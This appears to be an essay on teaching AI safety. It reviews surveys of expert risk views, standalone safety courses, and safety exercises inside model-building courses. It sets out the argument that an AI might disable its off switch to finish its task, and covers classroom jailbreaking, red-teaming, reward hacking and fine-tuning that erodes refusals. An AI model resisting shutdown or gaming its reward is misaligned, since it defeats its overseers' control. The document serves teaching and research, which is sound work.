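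If knowing how models are built were enough to judge their risks, people who work on machine learning should understand the main arguments about risk well. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested something close to this by emailing a survey to 1,090 people and getting 111 responses, mostly from academics. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Respondents rated how well they knew four machine learning terms and four terms from AI safety theory.

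No respondent was unfamiliar with machine learning algorithms, but 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence. The same was true of 58% for scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and of 33% for the alignment problem itself.

A learner wouldn't come across the argument for instrumental convergence by writing a tokenizer or an attention layer. The argument is that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on or acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of finishing its task if it keeps running, but a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first. Its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If it can disable the switch, its chance rises to 90%. The calculation is the same whether the task is curing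 a disease or booking a hotel, so the system doesn't need to hate people or have a survival instinct. The argument does require that the system plans towards a goal, and that the goal gives no weight to letting people switch the system off.

One of the main disagreements Field found was over whether the argument applies to real systems. Some respondents tended to see future AI as a controllable tool that people can always turn off, and others as an agent that might resist. The first group often appealed to how the models work. One respondent wrote that current language models have no intrinsic motivations or objectives. Yudkowsky and Soares draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same mechanics, which they see as producing behaviour that nobody wrote and nobody can reliably predict.

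The respondents least familiar with the safety concepts were also the least concerned. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the literature than from rejecting it.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Going by the published figures, only seven or eight respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that funded the survey. They knew the terms and were much more worried than the other respondents, so they may account for much of the correlation. Worry could also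 lead to familiarity, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Nine out of ten people did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

The abstract also wrongly states that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. That figure is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well, and the paper's table implies that at least 37% had heard of it.

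People can also understand an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 43% were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, the textbook term for choosing parameters that make the average loss on the training data as small as possible. Many of them must do this regularly. And 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, but only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence. So the survey probably exaggerates how much the experts had missed. It still shows that people often work on machine learning for years without learning the vocabulary of safety research, and a ten-week course is unlikely to teach it unless someone adds it to the syllabus.

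Field also ran a small experiment. The survey software gave each participant one of four short readings at random:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, on why alignment is a problem
- Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an older warning about several technologies
- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
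- a *WIRED* article on preventing malicious use of AI, which avoids the subject of existential risk and served as the comparison

Participants rated nine statements about AI risk before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to show that any of the readings had an effect. Field takes this as a sign that experts hold stable worldviews that are hard to shift. The small sample might be a simpler explanation. Only 87 people got past the readings, or about 22 for each one, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The readings also took less than five minutes, so the result doesn't show that several weeks of safety teaching would change nothing. It is, however, a reason not to rely on a single article to cover the whole subject.

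The disagreement among the people who invented much of this technology is stronger evidence that knowing how a model is built isn't enough to judge its risks. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and all three know how to train one. Hinton and Bengio argue that intelligent machines could endanger human civilisation, while LeCun has put the probability of an existential catastrophe below 1%. According to Field, roughly 40% of machine learning researchers in a much larger survey saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. At least some of these experts must be badly wrong, and nobody could work out which ones by taking more lessons on backpropagation (the method for calculating how to adjust each parameter).

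Knowing how language models work hasn't given people much foresight about them either. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former researchers in natural language processing, the field that helped to invent large language models. The growth and power of these models had taken many people in the field entirely by surprise. A technology's dangers are hard to judge without knowing how capable it will become, though people who fail to predict its success don't necessarily misjudge its dangers.

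Knowing how a model is built could still help people judge its risks, even though experts disagree about them. The experts disagree mostly about systems that don't exist yet, which no amount of knowledge about today's models could settle, and people without technical knowledge might do worse. To test this, researchers would need questions with answers they can check, such as whether a particular model will obey a command hidden in a web page. They could then compare the predictions of people who had taken a model-building course with those of similar people who hadn't. Surveys of concern can't replace this test, because they measure how worried people are rather than how well they judge risks.

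### How much does a non-builder need to know?

Many people who make decisions about AI will never train a model. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss whether they should have to learn how. At a conference on AI policy in Washington, two people asked Yudkowsky to explain how transformers work. When he began explaining attention in detail, they told him that they were AI programmers checking whether people who claimed to work on AI policy could explain transformers, and he was the only one so far who could.

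He was a bit worried by this, but he and Soares think people in AI policy probably don't need to be able to sketch the matrices used in attention. They would be more optimistic about a group of several dozen if at least one member could, in case an important fact depended on that kind of detail.

Some technical facts do matter for policy, in their view. One is that the computation needed for standard attention grows with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times as long can take a hundred times the computation unless someone finds a more efficient method. Another is that a handful of people at Google developed the transformer, which suggests that a small group could also produce the next breakthrough. A policy adviser could learn both facts in an afternoon, without writing any code.

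Yudkowsky and Soares's main reason for learning some of the mechanics of language models is that it shows people how little anyone understands them. Their example is SwiGLU, a component that improves the network inside a transformer. The paper that introduced it doesn't explain why it works and attributes its success to "divine benevolence". A person who knows this is better able to respond when someone from the industry says that AI is safe because it's "just math", or that only those at the cutting edge can understand the risks. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the second claim by saying that experts with real knowledge can usually point to the experiment or formula that outsiders have missed.

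This is a good test to apply to any expert, including those who predict disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, but general ignorance about how models work isn't enough to show that. A reader who learns the same facts about SwiGLU could share their view or decide that nobody can make confident forecasts of any kind. Either way, that reader would be harder to fool than someone who assumed that the engineers fully understood how models work.

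For some risks, knowing the subject a model advises on may matter more than knowing about the model. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, ran an online experiment in which 1,256 people used a financial assistant designed to seem more or less human. People who found the assistant more human-like generally trusted it more, and so saw less risk in following its advice. But those who knew a lot about finance saw more risk when the assistant seemed more human-like. Knowledge of finance, not of AI, separated the two groups, though the experiment didn't establish whose judgement was better. Subject knowledge may matter in the same way for advice on medicines or viruses, and a course on building language models doesn't teach pharmacology or virology.

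## Is a separate safety course the better place for it?

If learning to build a model doesn't by itself make people good judges of its risks, someone has to teach them safety directly. One proposal is to leave building courses as they are and teach safety in a separate course, with its own teacher and assignments.

### Full courses and unprepared teachers

The first practical argument for a separate course is that a course like CS336 is already full, so an extra week on red-teaming would have to replace a week on something else. Teachers of the theory of computation raise the same objection, and Dougherty (2026), in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, agrees that their courses are overcrowded. But he replies that machine learning and software engineering courses are under similar pressure and have still found room, since a useful module takes one class session or less. For example,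 he suggests a fifteen-minute discussion after students have proved Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can check every other program for a given kind of behaviour. The students then look for products whose advertised guarantees would contradict the theorem.

This is a good answer if the aim is to make students think. But students won't learn to red-team a model, or to train one to refuse harmful requests, in fifteen minutes, and much of the safety material that would suit a building course is this hands-on.

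Most instructors like the idea of teaching ethics. *Who Teaches AI Ethics?* (Aljedaani, PD and Aljohani, 2026) surveyed 91 instructors across the United States and found that they were strongly inclined to include AI ethics but faced several persistent barriers. *Incorporating Ethics in Computing Courses* (Smith, Payne and colleagues, 2023), an earlier survey of 138 computing instructors, found that 93% agreed that students gain value from discussing ethics in computing classes. Yet 42 instructors had left it out of the course they described, while 76 had included it.

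Only 40% of the 42, or about 17 people, said that specific barriers had stopped them. The researchers asked all 42 for their reasons and sorted the answers into six groups, without reporting how many people gave each:

- They wanted to leave ethics to other courses or departments.
- Other topics had priority.
- Their subject seemed unrelated to ethics.
- They had no control over the curriculum.
- They lacked time, incentives or encouragement.
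- They felt that ethics distracts students from core concepts.

On related questions, Smith and her colleagues found that 68% of the whole sample agreed that including ethics takes a substantial amount of an instructor's time. Among those who left ethics out, 40% thought it takes students' attention away from core concepts. The invitation mentioned ethics and offered no payment, so the sample probably leans towards people who care about the subject.

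Expertise may be a bigger problem than these answers suggest. Two thirds of the instructors felt confident about including ethics, and only 15% didn't. But one instructor doubted that many colleagues were competent to teach it, since it isn't part of their work or training. Safety research is probably even further from most lecturers' experience. Most of the experts Field surveyed knew little or nothing about scalable oversight. A lecturer with the same gap can teach the code for DPO well, but would struggle to explain how people might supervise a system more capable than themselves.

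Universities can ease these problems without removing them. *Designing Stakeholder-Based Pedagogy for AI Ethics Education* (Zhang, Suresh and Netter, 2025) reports interviews with 14 instructors at three private American universities that embed ethics in their technical courses. Eight were student teaching assistants, four were postdocs and two were faculty. Some estimated that a module took five to ten hours to develop, or even a few weeks. One postdoc wanted two sessions, one to set up a problem and one to work through responses, but got a single hour. Another instructor had about ten minutes a week. On one course, two people had to handle around 800 written student reflections, and several instructors said there was no clear way to assess such work. Those with training in philosophy found it easier to choose cases. The researchers describe these as themes and don't count how many people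 raised each one.

Both studies are about ethics in general. Adding safety material to a course on building language models would raise some different problems. Assessment might be easier, because a program can count how often a student's model refuses a harmful request.

A single cursory lecture could also do harm by making safety look solved. If students spend a course's only safety session training a model on a few hundred refusals, and then see the rate of unsafe answers fall, they could easily conclude that alignment just requires more refusals.

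Short teaching can also discourage students. *Failure modes of teaching AI safety*, written by a teacher preparing to run a safety course for the fourth time, warns that students may come to see misaligned AI as inevitable. It suggests emphasising the work on alignment and governance, and how students could contribute to it. One of the postdocs in the interviews found it "demoralizing" for students to hear how many people their systems affect and then have no idea what to do next. These are teachers' impressions. No source cited here compared students who had a token lecture with students who had none, so the harm is plausible but unproven.

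### What a whole course can cover

Three standalone courses from autumn 2025 show what a teacher can do with a full term. They differ a good deal in how much they expect students to know about building models.

CS120, Introduction to AI Safety, created by Stanford postdoctoral fellow Max Lamparth, seems to require the least technical background. The schedule from Stanford (2025) includes an optional recap of machine learning in the first week. For the final project, students can write a literature review or policy recommendations instead of running experiments. The lectures cover reward functions, human preferences, data, red-teaming, governance and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). One session is on scalable oversight, and another is on what intelligence is and whether it wants anything. Neither session would have an obvious place in CS336.

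According to Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), students in this graduate course need to be comfortable with proofs, probability and information theory, and able to train a basic neural network. The second of its 13 sessions covers how companies train modern language models. Later sessions cover jailbreaks, deception by models, economic effects, military uses and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

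Wang's lecture on post-training comes from the third course, UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025). The first four of its 16 lectures cover how language models work. Students write deep-learning code from scratch with an AI's help, learn about attention, pretraining, scaling laws and RLHF, and have a discussion titled "Building LLM from scratch". After a week on image generators and agents, they attack image classifiers and try to jailbreak TritonGPT, the university's own chatbot. They then study data poisoning, privacy and watermarking, which hides a detectable signal in a model's output. One lecture covers existential threats, and the class then discusses its opinions "after learning how GenAI works".

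A quarter of Wang's safety course, DSC 291, is largely capability content, presumably because he thinks students need it to follow the rest. A separate safety course therefore doesn't fully separate the two subjects. Students who also take a building course will hear about attention twice, while those who take only DSC 291 will get a short version of both subjects.

A safety course can avoid the overlap by setting stricter entry requirements. UMass Amherst's *COMPSCI 684 Trustworthy & Responsible AI* (2026) assumes that students have already taken classes in language processing, machine learning and security. That leaves more time for attacks on models and for what current research can and can't guarantee, but a beginner would need to take three other courses first.

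### How the Harvard course went

Boaz Barak, the computer scientist who taught CS 2881r, capped enrolment to keep discussion manageable and because computing power was limited. In his *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), he told applicants to complete a "homework zero" before term by replicating a version of an experiment on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Roy Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, writes in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course* that 274 people filled in the interest form and about 70 took the course. The Stanford and San Diego course sites don't give enrolment figures.

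The practical work went well. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, written during the term, Barak says he had feared that students wouldn't have time to do anything useful in the small experiments they presented in class. He was pleasantly surprised, and thought even the failed experiments were worth presenting. All the students also replicated one of five safety papers with a small change, such as testing a different model, and then did a final project. One group's project, shown on the page for Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025), was on subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's output can pick up its hidden traits, such as liking owls, even if the output is only lists of numbers. Students could hardly do this much in one safety lecture at the end of a course on building models.

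Rinberg recommends having students replicate a paper's main figure because it is hard to do and easy to check. Requiring a meaningful change stops them from just running a coding agent on the paper's published code, though he notes that better AI tools may eventually make even that too easy.

Students liked the course. In the official evaluation from Harvard (2025), 35 of them rated it 4.43 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.99 for the department. Their main complaints were about organisation. The final projects started in early November and were due in early December, and students often learned the requirements late. Feedback on their work scored 3.59, slightly below the department's average.

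Some also wanted more technical depth, including problem sets. Barak calls the course a "tasting menu" and says that many of its topics deserve their own course, though he isn't sure he wants to change this. His experience weakens the claim that a whole course on safety covers its topics in depth, since the depth came from the projects. The course had 13 sessions to cover topics from jailbreaks to military AI, so most got a single class, which is about what a course on building language models could give one of them.

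Those projects needed a lot of staff time and some money. The course had one professor and four teaching assistants, and every project group had to meet one of the assistants. Barak reimbursed up to about $500 of costs for each final project, though most groups spent much less. Rinberg doubts the course would have gone as well if it had been designed for undergraduates. About half the students were undergraduates, but experienced ones, and he thinks the format relied on people who wanted to learn and would put up with vague instructions.

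### The teacher's ties to OpenAI

Barak also works part-time on OpenAI's alignment team. He discloses this on the course site, where he writes that he would count it as a great success if graduates worked on AI safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors. In his mid-term post he said he wasn't yet sure how well he was handling the potential conflict of interest. He was trying to find a range of speakers, but those from OpenAI were more likely to accept, and he knew OpenAI's methods best.

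A commenter on Rinberg's post welcomed the course but worried about this connection. OpenAI writes on its alignment blog that it wants to develop and deploy AI capable of recursive self-improvement. The commenter thought this was at least as dangerous as creating mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and feared that such courses would dismiss the issue and focus on short-term harms that could embarrass AI companies.

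Another commenter replied that ties to OpenAI aren't a problem in themselves, as long as the teacher makes clear that many reasonable people find the AI companies' conduct highly irresponsible. The commenter somewhat trusted Barak to do this, and was more concerned that people with stronger worries about AI rarely get to teach such a course because of who gets academic jobs in computer science.

The published schedule addresses part of the first commenter's worry. It devotes one session to recursive self-improvement and another to scheming and deception, with guests from Redwood Research and Apollo Research, two organisations that study AI safety. But a teacher can cover a topic without presenting much criticism of it. One student wrote in the evaluation that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel". The student wanted far more debate, and thought putting almost every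 class on YouTube kept discussions from becoming controversial.

Nobody else in the published comments put it so strongly, though Rinberg also reports a fairly strong desire among students for more time to question the speakers. Of the ten guest lecturers on the schedule, four worked at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind, so an industry slant would have been a risk even if Barak had no job at OpenAI. Guest lecturers from AI companies also spoke in CS120, and the AI company Thinking Machines gave DSC 291 students access to its training service. Universities that want teachers with recent experience of frontier models will often have to accept ties like these, and teachers should at least disclose them.

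### The people who don't enrol

A more basic problem is that people who choose a safety course tend to care about safety already. Everyone in CS 2881r had to apply and do homework before getting a place. In *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, Jay, Natalia and Atticus explain why they took the course. Jay was already helping to run Harvard's student group on AI safety.

The course did reach some people who weren't already committed. The evaluation form let students tick several reasons for enrolling, and 22 ticked "elective" while 14 ticked a departmental requirement, probably because the course counted towards one. One student wasn't very frightened of AI and left with the same research interests, but valued the introduction. Another had come with an interest in bias, privacy and the environment, and found the technical side of safety eye-opening. But an engineer who finds the subject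 tedious is unlikely to spend part of the summer replicating a safety paper to get in.

Another objection to a separate course is that it teaches builders that ethics is not their responsibility. In *AI Ethics for Everyone*, Fiesler (2026) criticises education and industry for treating ethics as a specialisation, "or someone else's job". A faculty member interviewed by Zhang and colleagues said that if students learn only to implement algorithms while other people think about how to use them, that attitude "absolves you of the responsibility to think about it". *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) compares AI with structural engineering, which has no separate profession of "ethical" structural engineers. Embedding ethics in technical classes avoids both problems because, as Fiesler notes in a set of slides, everyone who takes those classes then encounters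 it.

Some evidence suggests that separation affects teachers in this way. One of the instructors surveyed by Smith and colleagues left ethics out because there was too much technical material and another part of the curriculum covered ethics. A standalone course gives every other teacher in the department the same excuse. It is less clear that students draw the same conclusion. Dougherty writes that people took up embedded teaching partly because they recognized that standalone ethics courses didn't reliably affect students' technical work, but this doesn't show that embedded teaching works better.

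Having safety specialists doesn't have to excuse everyone else from learning about safety. Construction has fire-safety engineers, but architects still have to learn where to put the exits. The objection applies mainly to a safety course that replaces safety material in other courses.

### Requiring both courses

A university could solve the problem of self-selection by requiring everyone in a model-building course to take a safety course too. The University of Amsterdam does something similar by requiring every student in its AI master's programme to take a course on fairness, accountability, confidentiality and transparency, according to *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022).

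A separate safety course is easier to require in a specialist degree than in a general one. Dougherty cites a review of 250 computing programmes in which 33% required a standalone ethics course, and another of 100 American bachelor's programmes in which 55% required some ethics teaching, whether standalone or embedded. *Navigating the Ethical and Societal Impacts of Generative AI* (2025) describes a study of 17 Brazilian universities where only about 30% of ethics-related courses were compulsory. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) reports a survey in which 60% of respondents had no required AI course in their general computing degree. To require both an AI course and a safety course, their departments would have to make two more courses compulsory.

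A separate safety course takes the place of another course the student could have taken. CS 2881r students reported about 5.5 hours of work a week outside class. Including the weekly class of two and three-quarter hours, that comes to roughly 107 hours over 13 weeks. The UMass course is worth 3 credits, around a tenth of a typical American master's degree, not counting prerequisites.

A large department would struggle to staff a course like Harvard's. Harvard had one staff member for every 14 students, so a department that put 1,000 students a year through the same course would need about 70. Georgia Tech has thousands of computing students and an ethics requirement for undergraduates, which it teaches mostly through a large lecture course because it can't afford small sections. Its computer science master's programmes have no such requirement. A large lecture course on safety would reach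 students who aren't interested in the subject, but it would lose the project meetings that made the Harvard course work, and it would have fewer of the willing students Rinberg thought the Harvard course depended on.

A degree requirement can't reach someone working through Raschka's book or Karpathy's code at home. They could follow much of CS 2881r for free, since Harvard posted most of the lectures on YouTube and a commenter on Barak's post added the curriculum to a self-study site for AI safety. But they would have to look for it, and the videos they learned model-building from may give them little reason to. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* cites earlier research that found AI courses on YouTube neglected ethics in favour of technical content. The surest way to reach these learners with safety material is to add it to the code and exercises they already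 use, though they could still skip it.

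## What would safety material inside a building course look like?

A safety exercise inside a building course would reach engineers who would never choose a safety course. The optional part of CS336's fifth assignment is a detailed example. Learners turn an untuned model into a chatbot that refuses some requests, running safety tests along the way. The main training method can also make a model more useful, so it is hard to say how much of the assignment is safety material.

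### Stanford's optional assignment

The learner starts with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, and runs four tests before changing it. MMLU tests knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, tests reasoning. AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, tests chat quality. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo and picks the better one. The larger model also judges whether each answer in the fourth test, SimpleSafetyTests, is unsafe.

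*SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) contains 100 prompts that almost any model should refuse, 20 in each of five areas: suicide, self-harm and eating disorders; physical harm; illegal items; scams and fraud; and child abuse. The researchers tried them on 15 models. Without a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request), Claude 2.1 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave no unsafe answers, while the open model Dolly v2 gave 69.

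A clean score is weak evidence that a model is safe. A model that answers 3% of such prompts unsafely would still pass all 100 about one time in twenty. The prompts are also blunt requests in English, with no attempt to trick the model. Vidgen and colleagues accept that a perfect score shows only that the test found no problem, and recommend the test as a first check.

The system prompt also affects test results. When Vidgen and colleagues added one telling the models to be careful and avoid harmful content, the share of unsafe answers fell from 25% to 16% on average. Stanford gives the base model a similar instruction. A learner who changed the system prompt between the first test and the last couldn't tell how much of any improvement came from training.

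Stanford uses a model as the judge partly to spare students from reading dozens of disturbing answers, but automatic judges make mistakes. Vidgen and colleagues compared five of them with trained human annotators, and the best, GPT-4 with a purpose-written prompt, was right 89% of the time. At that rate about 11 of a learner's 100 verdicts would be wrong, so the judge's errors might account for a fall from 30 unsafe answers to 25. Stanford's judge is newer and may well be better, though the handout doesn't give its accuracy.

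Students check the judge by reading ten answers that it marked unsafe and noting any they consider safe. This can reveal false alarms, but not unsafe answers that the judge marked safe. To look for those, students could also read ten answers it marked safe, which would take a few more minutes.

The learner then fine-tunes the model on a large set of ordinary chats mixed with examples of safe responses to harmful requests. The safety examples come from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), whose co-authors include the CS336 lecturer Tatsunori Hashimoto. In that paper, a few hundred examples made a model safer without making it significantly worse on standard tests of ability. But models given too much of this training refused harmless requests that looked like harmful ones.

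After fine-tuning, the learner repeats all four tests and red-teams the model by hand, trying to use it for three malicious purposes and recording what happens. The learner then does preference training on pairs of answers that Anthropic collected, each marked with the answer a human chose. Anthropic deliberately let the annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, so Stanford has students read a few pairs of each kind and say whether they agree with the choices.

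Finally, the learner measures chat quality and safety again. Stanford also has them repeat the knowledge and maths tests to look for an "alignment tax", a loss of ability caused by the training.

The assignment doesn't specifically test whether the model refuses too much. A model that refused everything would do very badly on AlpacaEval, but one that refused only harmless questions with alarming words in them might not. A badly trained model might refuse, for example, to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) provides 250 safe prompts for testing this and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Adding XSTest would take little new code, since the learner already has a script for running prompts through the model.

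### What the DPO loss rewards

The assignment uses DPO for preference training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method to avoid the separate reward function that RLHF needs.

RLHF trains a model to get high rewards without moving too far from where it started, and Rafailov and colleagues worked out what the model with the best balance between the two would look like. For that model, the reward of an answer equals β times the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair have the same prompt, so this extra term cancels in the difference between their rewards, which is all that RLHF's formula for people's preferences uses. What remains contains only probabilities that the learner can compute:

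loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x) ) − log( π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x) ) ] )

- x is the prompt, y₁ the preferred answer and y₂ the rejected one.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y.
- π₀(y|x) is the probability from the reference model, a frozen copy made before preference training began.
- Each log(π/π₀) is a log-ratio. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if training has made it less likely.
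- σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- β sets how strongly the method holds the model near the reference. Stanford suggests 0.1.

At the start of training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both log-ratios are 0. The sigmoid of 0 is 0.5, and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. Suppose that after some training the preferred answer has a log-ratio of +2, which makes it about seven times as likely as before, and the rejected answer has a log-ratio of −3, which makes it about a twentieth as likely. The difference is 5. Multiplying by β (0.1) gives 0.5, whose sigmoid is 0.622, so the loss falls to 0.474.

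The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so values of −1 and −6 also give a loss of 0.474, although both answers have become less likely. If the preferred answer is a refusal, the loss can therefore fall while that refusal becomes less likely and some third kind of answer replaces it. A student who watches only the loss would miss this, which is a good reason to test the model's behaviour after training.

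Nothing in the formula is about safety. If the learner swaps the labels in the example, so that the answer with the log-ratio of −3 is preferred, the loss becomes 0.974 and training pushes the model in the opposite direction. The code is the same in both cases, so the difference in what the model learns comes from the preference data.

In *Machine Learning HW7 RLHF* (鄭, 袁 and 陳, 2025), a homework from National Taiwan University, students use preference training to change the opinion a language model expresses. They get 50 questions on whether AI should generate art in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli, each with one supporting and one opposing answer. They train Llama 3 8B to prefer the opposing answers, then start again from the original model and train it to prefer the supporting ones. Each run takes two or three minutes on a T4, an older graphics processor available free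 through Google Colab. Students also ask the trained model about Disney-style art and Bach-style music, and put the original question in Chinese, to see how far the change extends beyond the training questions.

### Is preference training safety material?

A building course has good reason to teach DPO, since a learner who can run it can train a model to refuse harmful requests and study how those refusals fail. But DPO is not itself safety material. Wang tells students in his safety course that post-training methods are "not just for safety", because they also improve instruction following and reasoning.

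DPO can train models on any kind of preference, not only preferences about safety. Rafailov and colleagues first used it to train models to write positive film reviews, summarise Reddit posts and respond helpfully in conversation. They concluded that it "meaningfully reduces the barrier" to training language models on human preferences. *Role of SFT in RL Tuning of Qwen2.5*, a Stanford student project, applied it to UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. Even in Stanford's optional assignment on what the course calls "safety alignment", three of the four preference files are about helpfulness and one is about harmlessness.

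It makes more sense to classify an exercise by its data and tests than by its training method. Training with DPO on chat quality is capability content, even if the lecture has "alignment" in its title. The same code becomes safety material when the learner chooses data to prevent some harm, or measures how training changed harmful behaviour. Most of the safety material in Stanford's optional part is therefore in its refusal examples, harmlessness data, SimpleSafetyTests and red-teaming.

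A course can add safety material without adding a new training method. In *CSE 5525 Default Project Spring 2026* (2026), from a course on language processing, students turn a base model into an assistant. The evaluation covers safety, instruction following, maths and coding, so a student who improves one can see how the others changed.

### An exercise for each stage

Stanford's optional part is too big for most courses to require. Besides the long fine-tuning run, it needs two graphics processors with more than 80 gigabytes of memory each just to run the judge. Smaller models need less computing power. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (Pant, 2025) used the same Anthropic data with a model of only 350 million parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning worked better than DPO in that study, so a learner with a small model shouldn't expect the more sophisticated method to work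 better.

A course could also spread the safety material out, with an exercise of an hour or two at each stage.

An exercise in inspecting and filtering data largely exists already. In CS336's required data assignment, students run ready-made classifiers for toxic and sexual content over web pages, compare the results with their own judgement on 20 random examples, and choose a filtering threshold. But if 2% of pages are harmful, a random sample of 20 has a 67% chance of containing none. It would be better for students to read 20 pages that the classifier flagged and 20 that scored just below the threshold.

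Students would probably find that many of the flagged pages are harmless. Suppose that 20 pages in 1,000 are harmful, and that the classifier catches 18 of them but also flags 5% of the rest. It flags 67 pages, of which 49 are harmless. Some mistakes have causes that students can spot. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) describes a classifier that gave higher toxicity scores to text with many capital letters and was too sensitive to words such as "fear" and "army". The researchers were using a classifier trained on modern web text on a collection with many scanned documents, so students working with web pages may see different mistakes.

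Students could also run the classifier on a sample from a cleaned collection. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) reports that two popular cleaned collections, C4 and FineWeb, often still contain hate speech and misinformation.

Stanford ends the data assignment with a leaderboard that ranks students by their model's perplexity on a fixed set of web text. Students can use any or none of their filters, so a student who finds that removing toxic pages worsens perplexity has a reason to put them back. Requiring a toxicity figure next to each score would at least make the trade-off visible.

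**Testing for a harmful capability.** SimpleSafetyTests measures whether a model will help with something harmful, not whether it can. A model may comply with a request but give useless instructions, or refuse a request it could have answered correctly. Students can learn the difference using a harmless subject, though a teacher would have to write the exercise.

For example, students could use 50 preference pairs to train a small chat model to refuse all questions about baking. They would then give the original and new models a multiple-choice test on baking, comparing the probabilities each model assigns to the options so that neither can avoid answering. Guessing would score 25%. If the original scored 60% and the new model 57%, the training would have hidden the knowledge without removing much of it. Students could then try to recover the knowledge by rephrasing questions, and check whether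 the new model also refuses questions about soup. A tester would use the same method on a dangerous subject, but here students don't have to handle dangerous information.

**Measuring safety after other training.** Training can also weaken a model's refusals unintentionally. In *Homework 6* (馮, 劉 and 吳, 2025), another assignment from National Taiwan University, students fine-tune Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small chat model, on school maths problems. In the assignment's example, the model refuses a request about criminal hacking before the maths training and answers it afterwards. Students have to improve the model's maths while keeping its answers safe.

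Six of the exercise's ten marks depend on beating a series of targets, and students must beat both the maths and safety figures to get each mark. The easiest public target is 28% of maths answers correct and 55.8% of responses safe, and the hardest is 45.5% and 72.5%. A full attempt takes 5 to 14 hours on a T4 GPU, most of it unattended. CS336 already requires students to train a model on maths, so it could include a short version of this exercise by adding a safety test before and after that training. The starting model would need some safety training, since a base model refuses so few requests that there would be little drop to measure.

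Teachers should explain that fine-tuning can make a model less safe but doesn't always. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) write in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* that fine-tuning for new tasks often reduces safety. But *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that safety training survived in four open models after they were trained with DPO to be more helpful as agents. The researchers had expected safety to get dramatically worse. Students who find no loss of safety may therefore have done nothing wrong.

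Students can observe a reward being exploited without training a model. In best-of-N, which Wang covers in his safety course, the model writes N answers to a prompt and a reward function picks the highest-scoring one. Students could try N = 1, 4, 16 and 64, and rate some of the winning answers themselves without knowing which N they came from. The average reward of the winning answers will rise with N, but if the reward is flawed, the students' own ratings may level off or fall. Notes in Stanford's *Appendix A. Guest Lecture* call this reward overoptimization, and use "reward hacking" for outputs that exploit quirks in the reward model or in the annotators' choices.

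A bias toward length is a good flaw to look for. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4, as a judge, favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. When they asked it only which summary was better, it chose DPO's summaries over those from an older method 47% of the time. When they also asked which was more concise, it chose DPO's 54% of the time, closer to the human judges' 58%. If students can't exploit the class's reward model in an afternoon, the teacher can substitute one that simply counts words.

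**Probing a model's internals.** National Taiwan University's *Machine Learning 2025 Spring* (2025) lists whole homeworks on understanding the transformer and on editing a model. In a two-hour exercise, students could train a probe, a simple classifier whose input is the numbers inside the network. They would run XSTest's 450 prompts through the model and save h, the list of numbers a middle layer produces at each prompt's last token. They would then fit weights w and a constant b so that σ(w·h + b) estimates the probability that a prompt is unsafe.

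With 768 numbers per prompt and only 225 prompts to learn from, a probe can usually fit its training examples perfectly even if the labels are random, so students need to test it on the other 225. Calling all of those safe would be right about 56% of the time. Much higher accuracy would show that the model's internal numbers contain information about whether a request is harmful, but students will need reminding that it wouldn't show that this information affects whether the model refuses.

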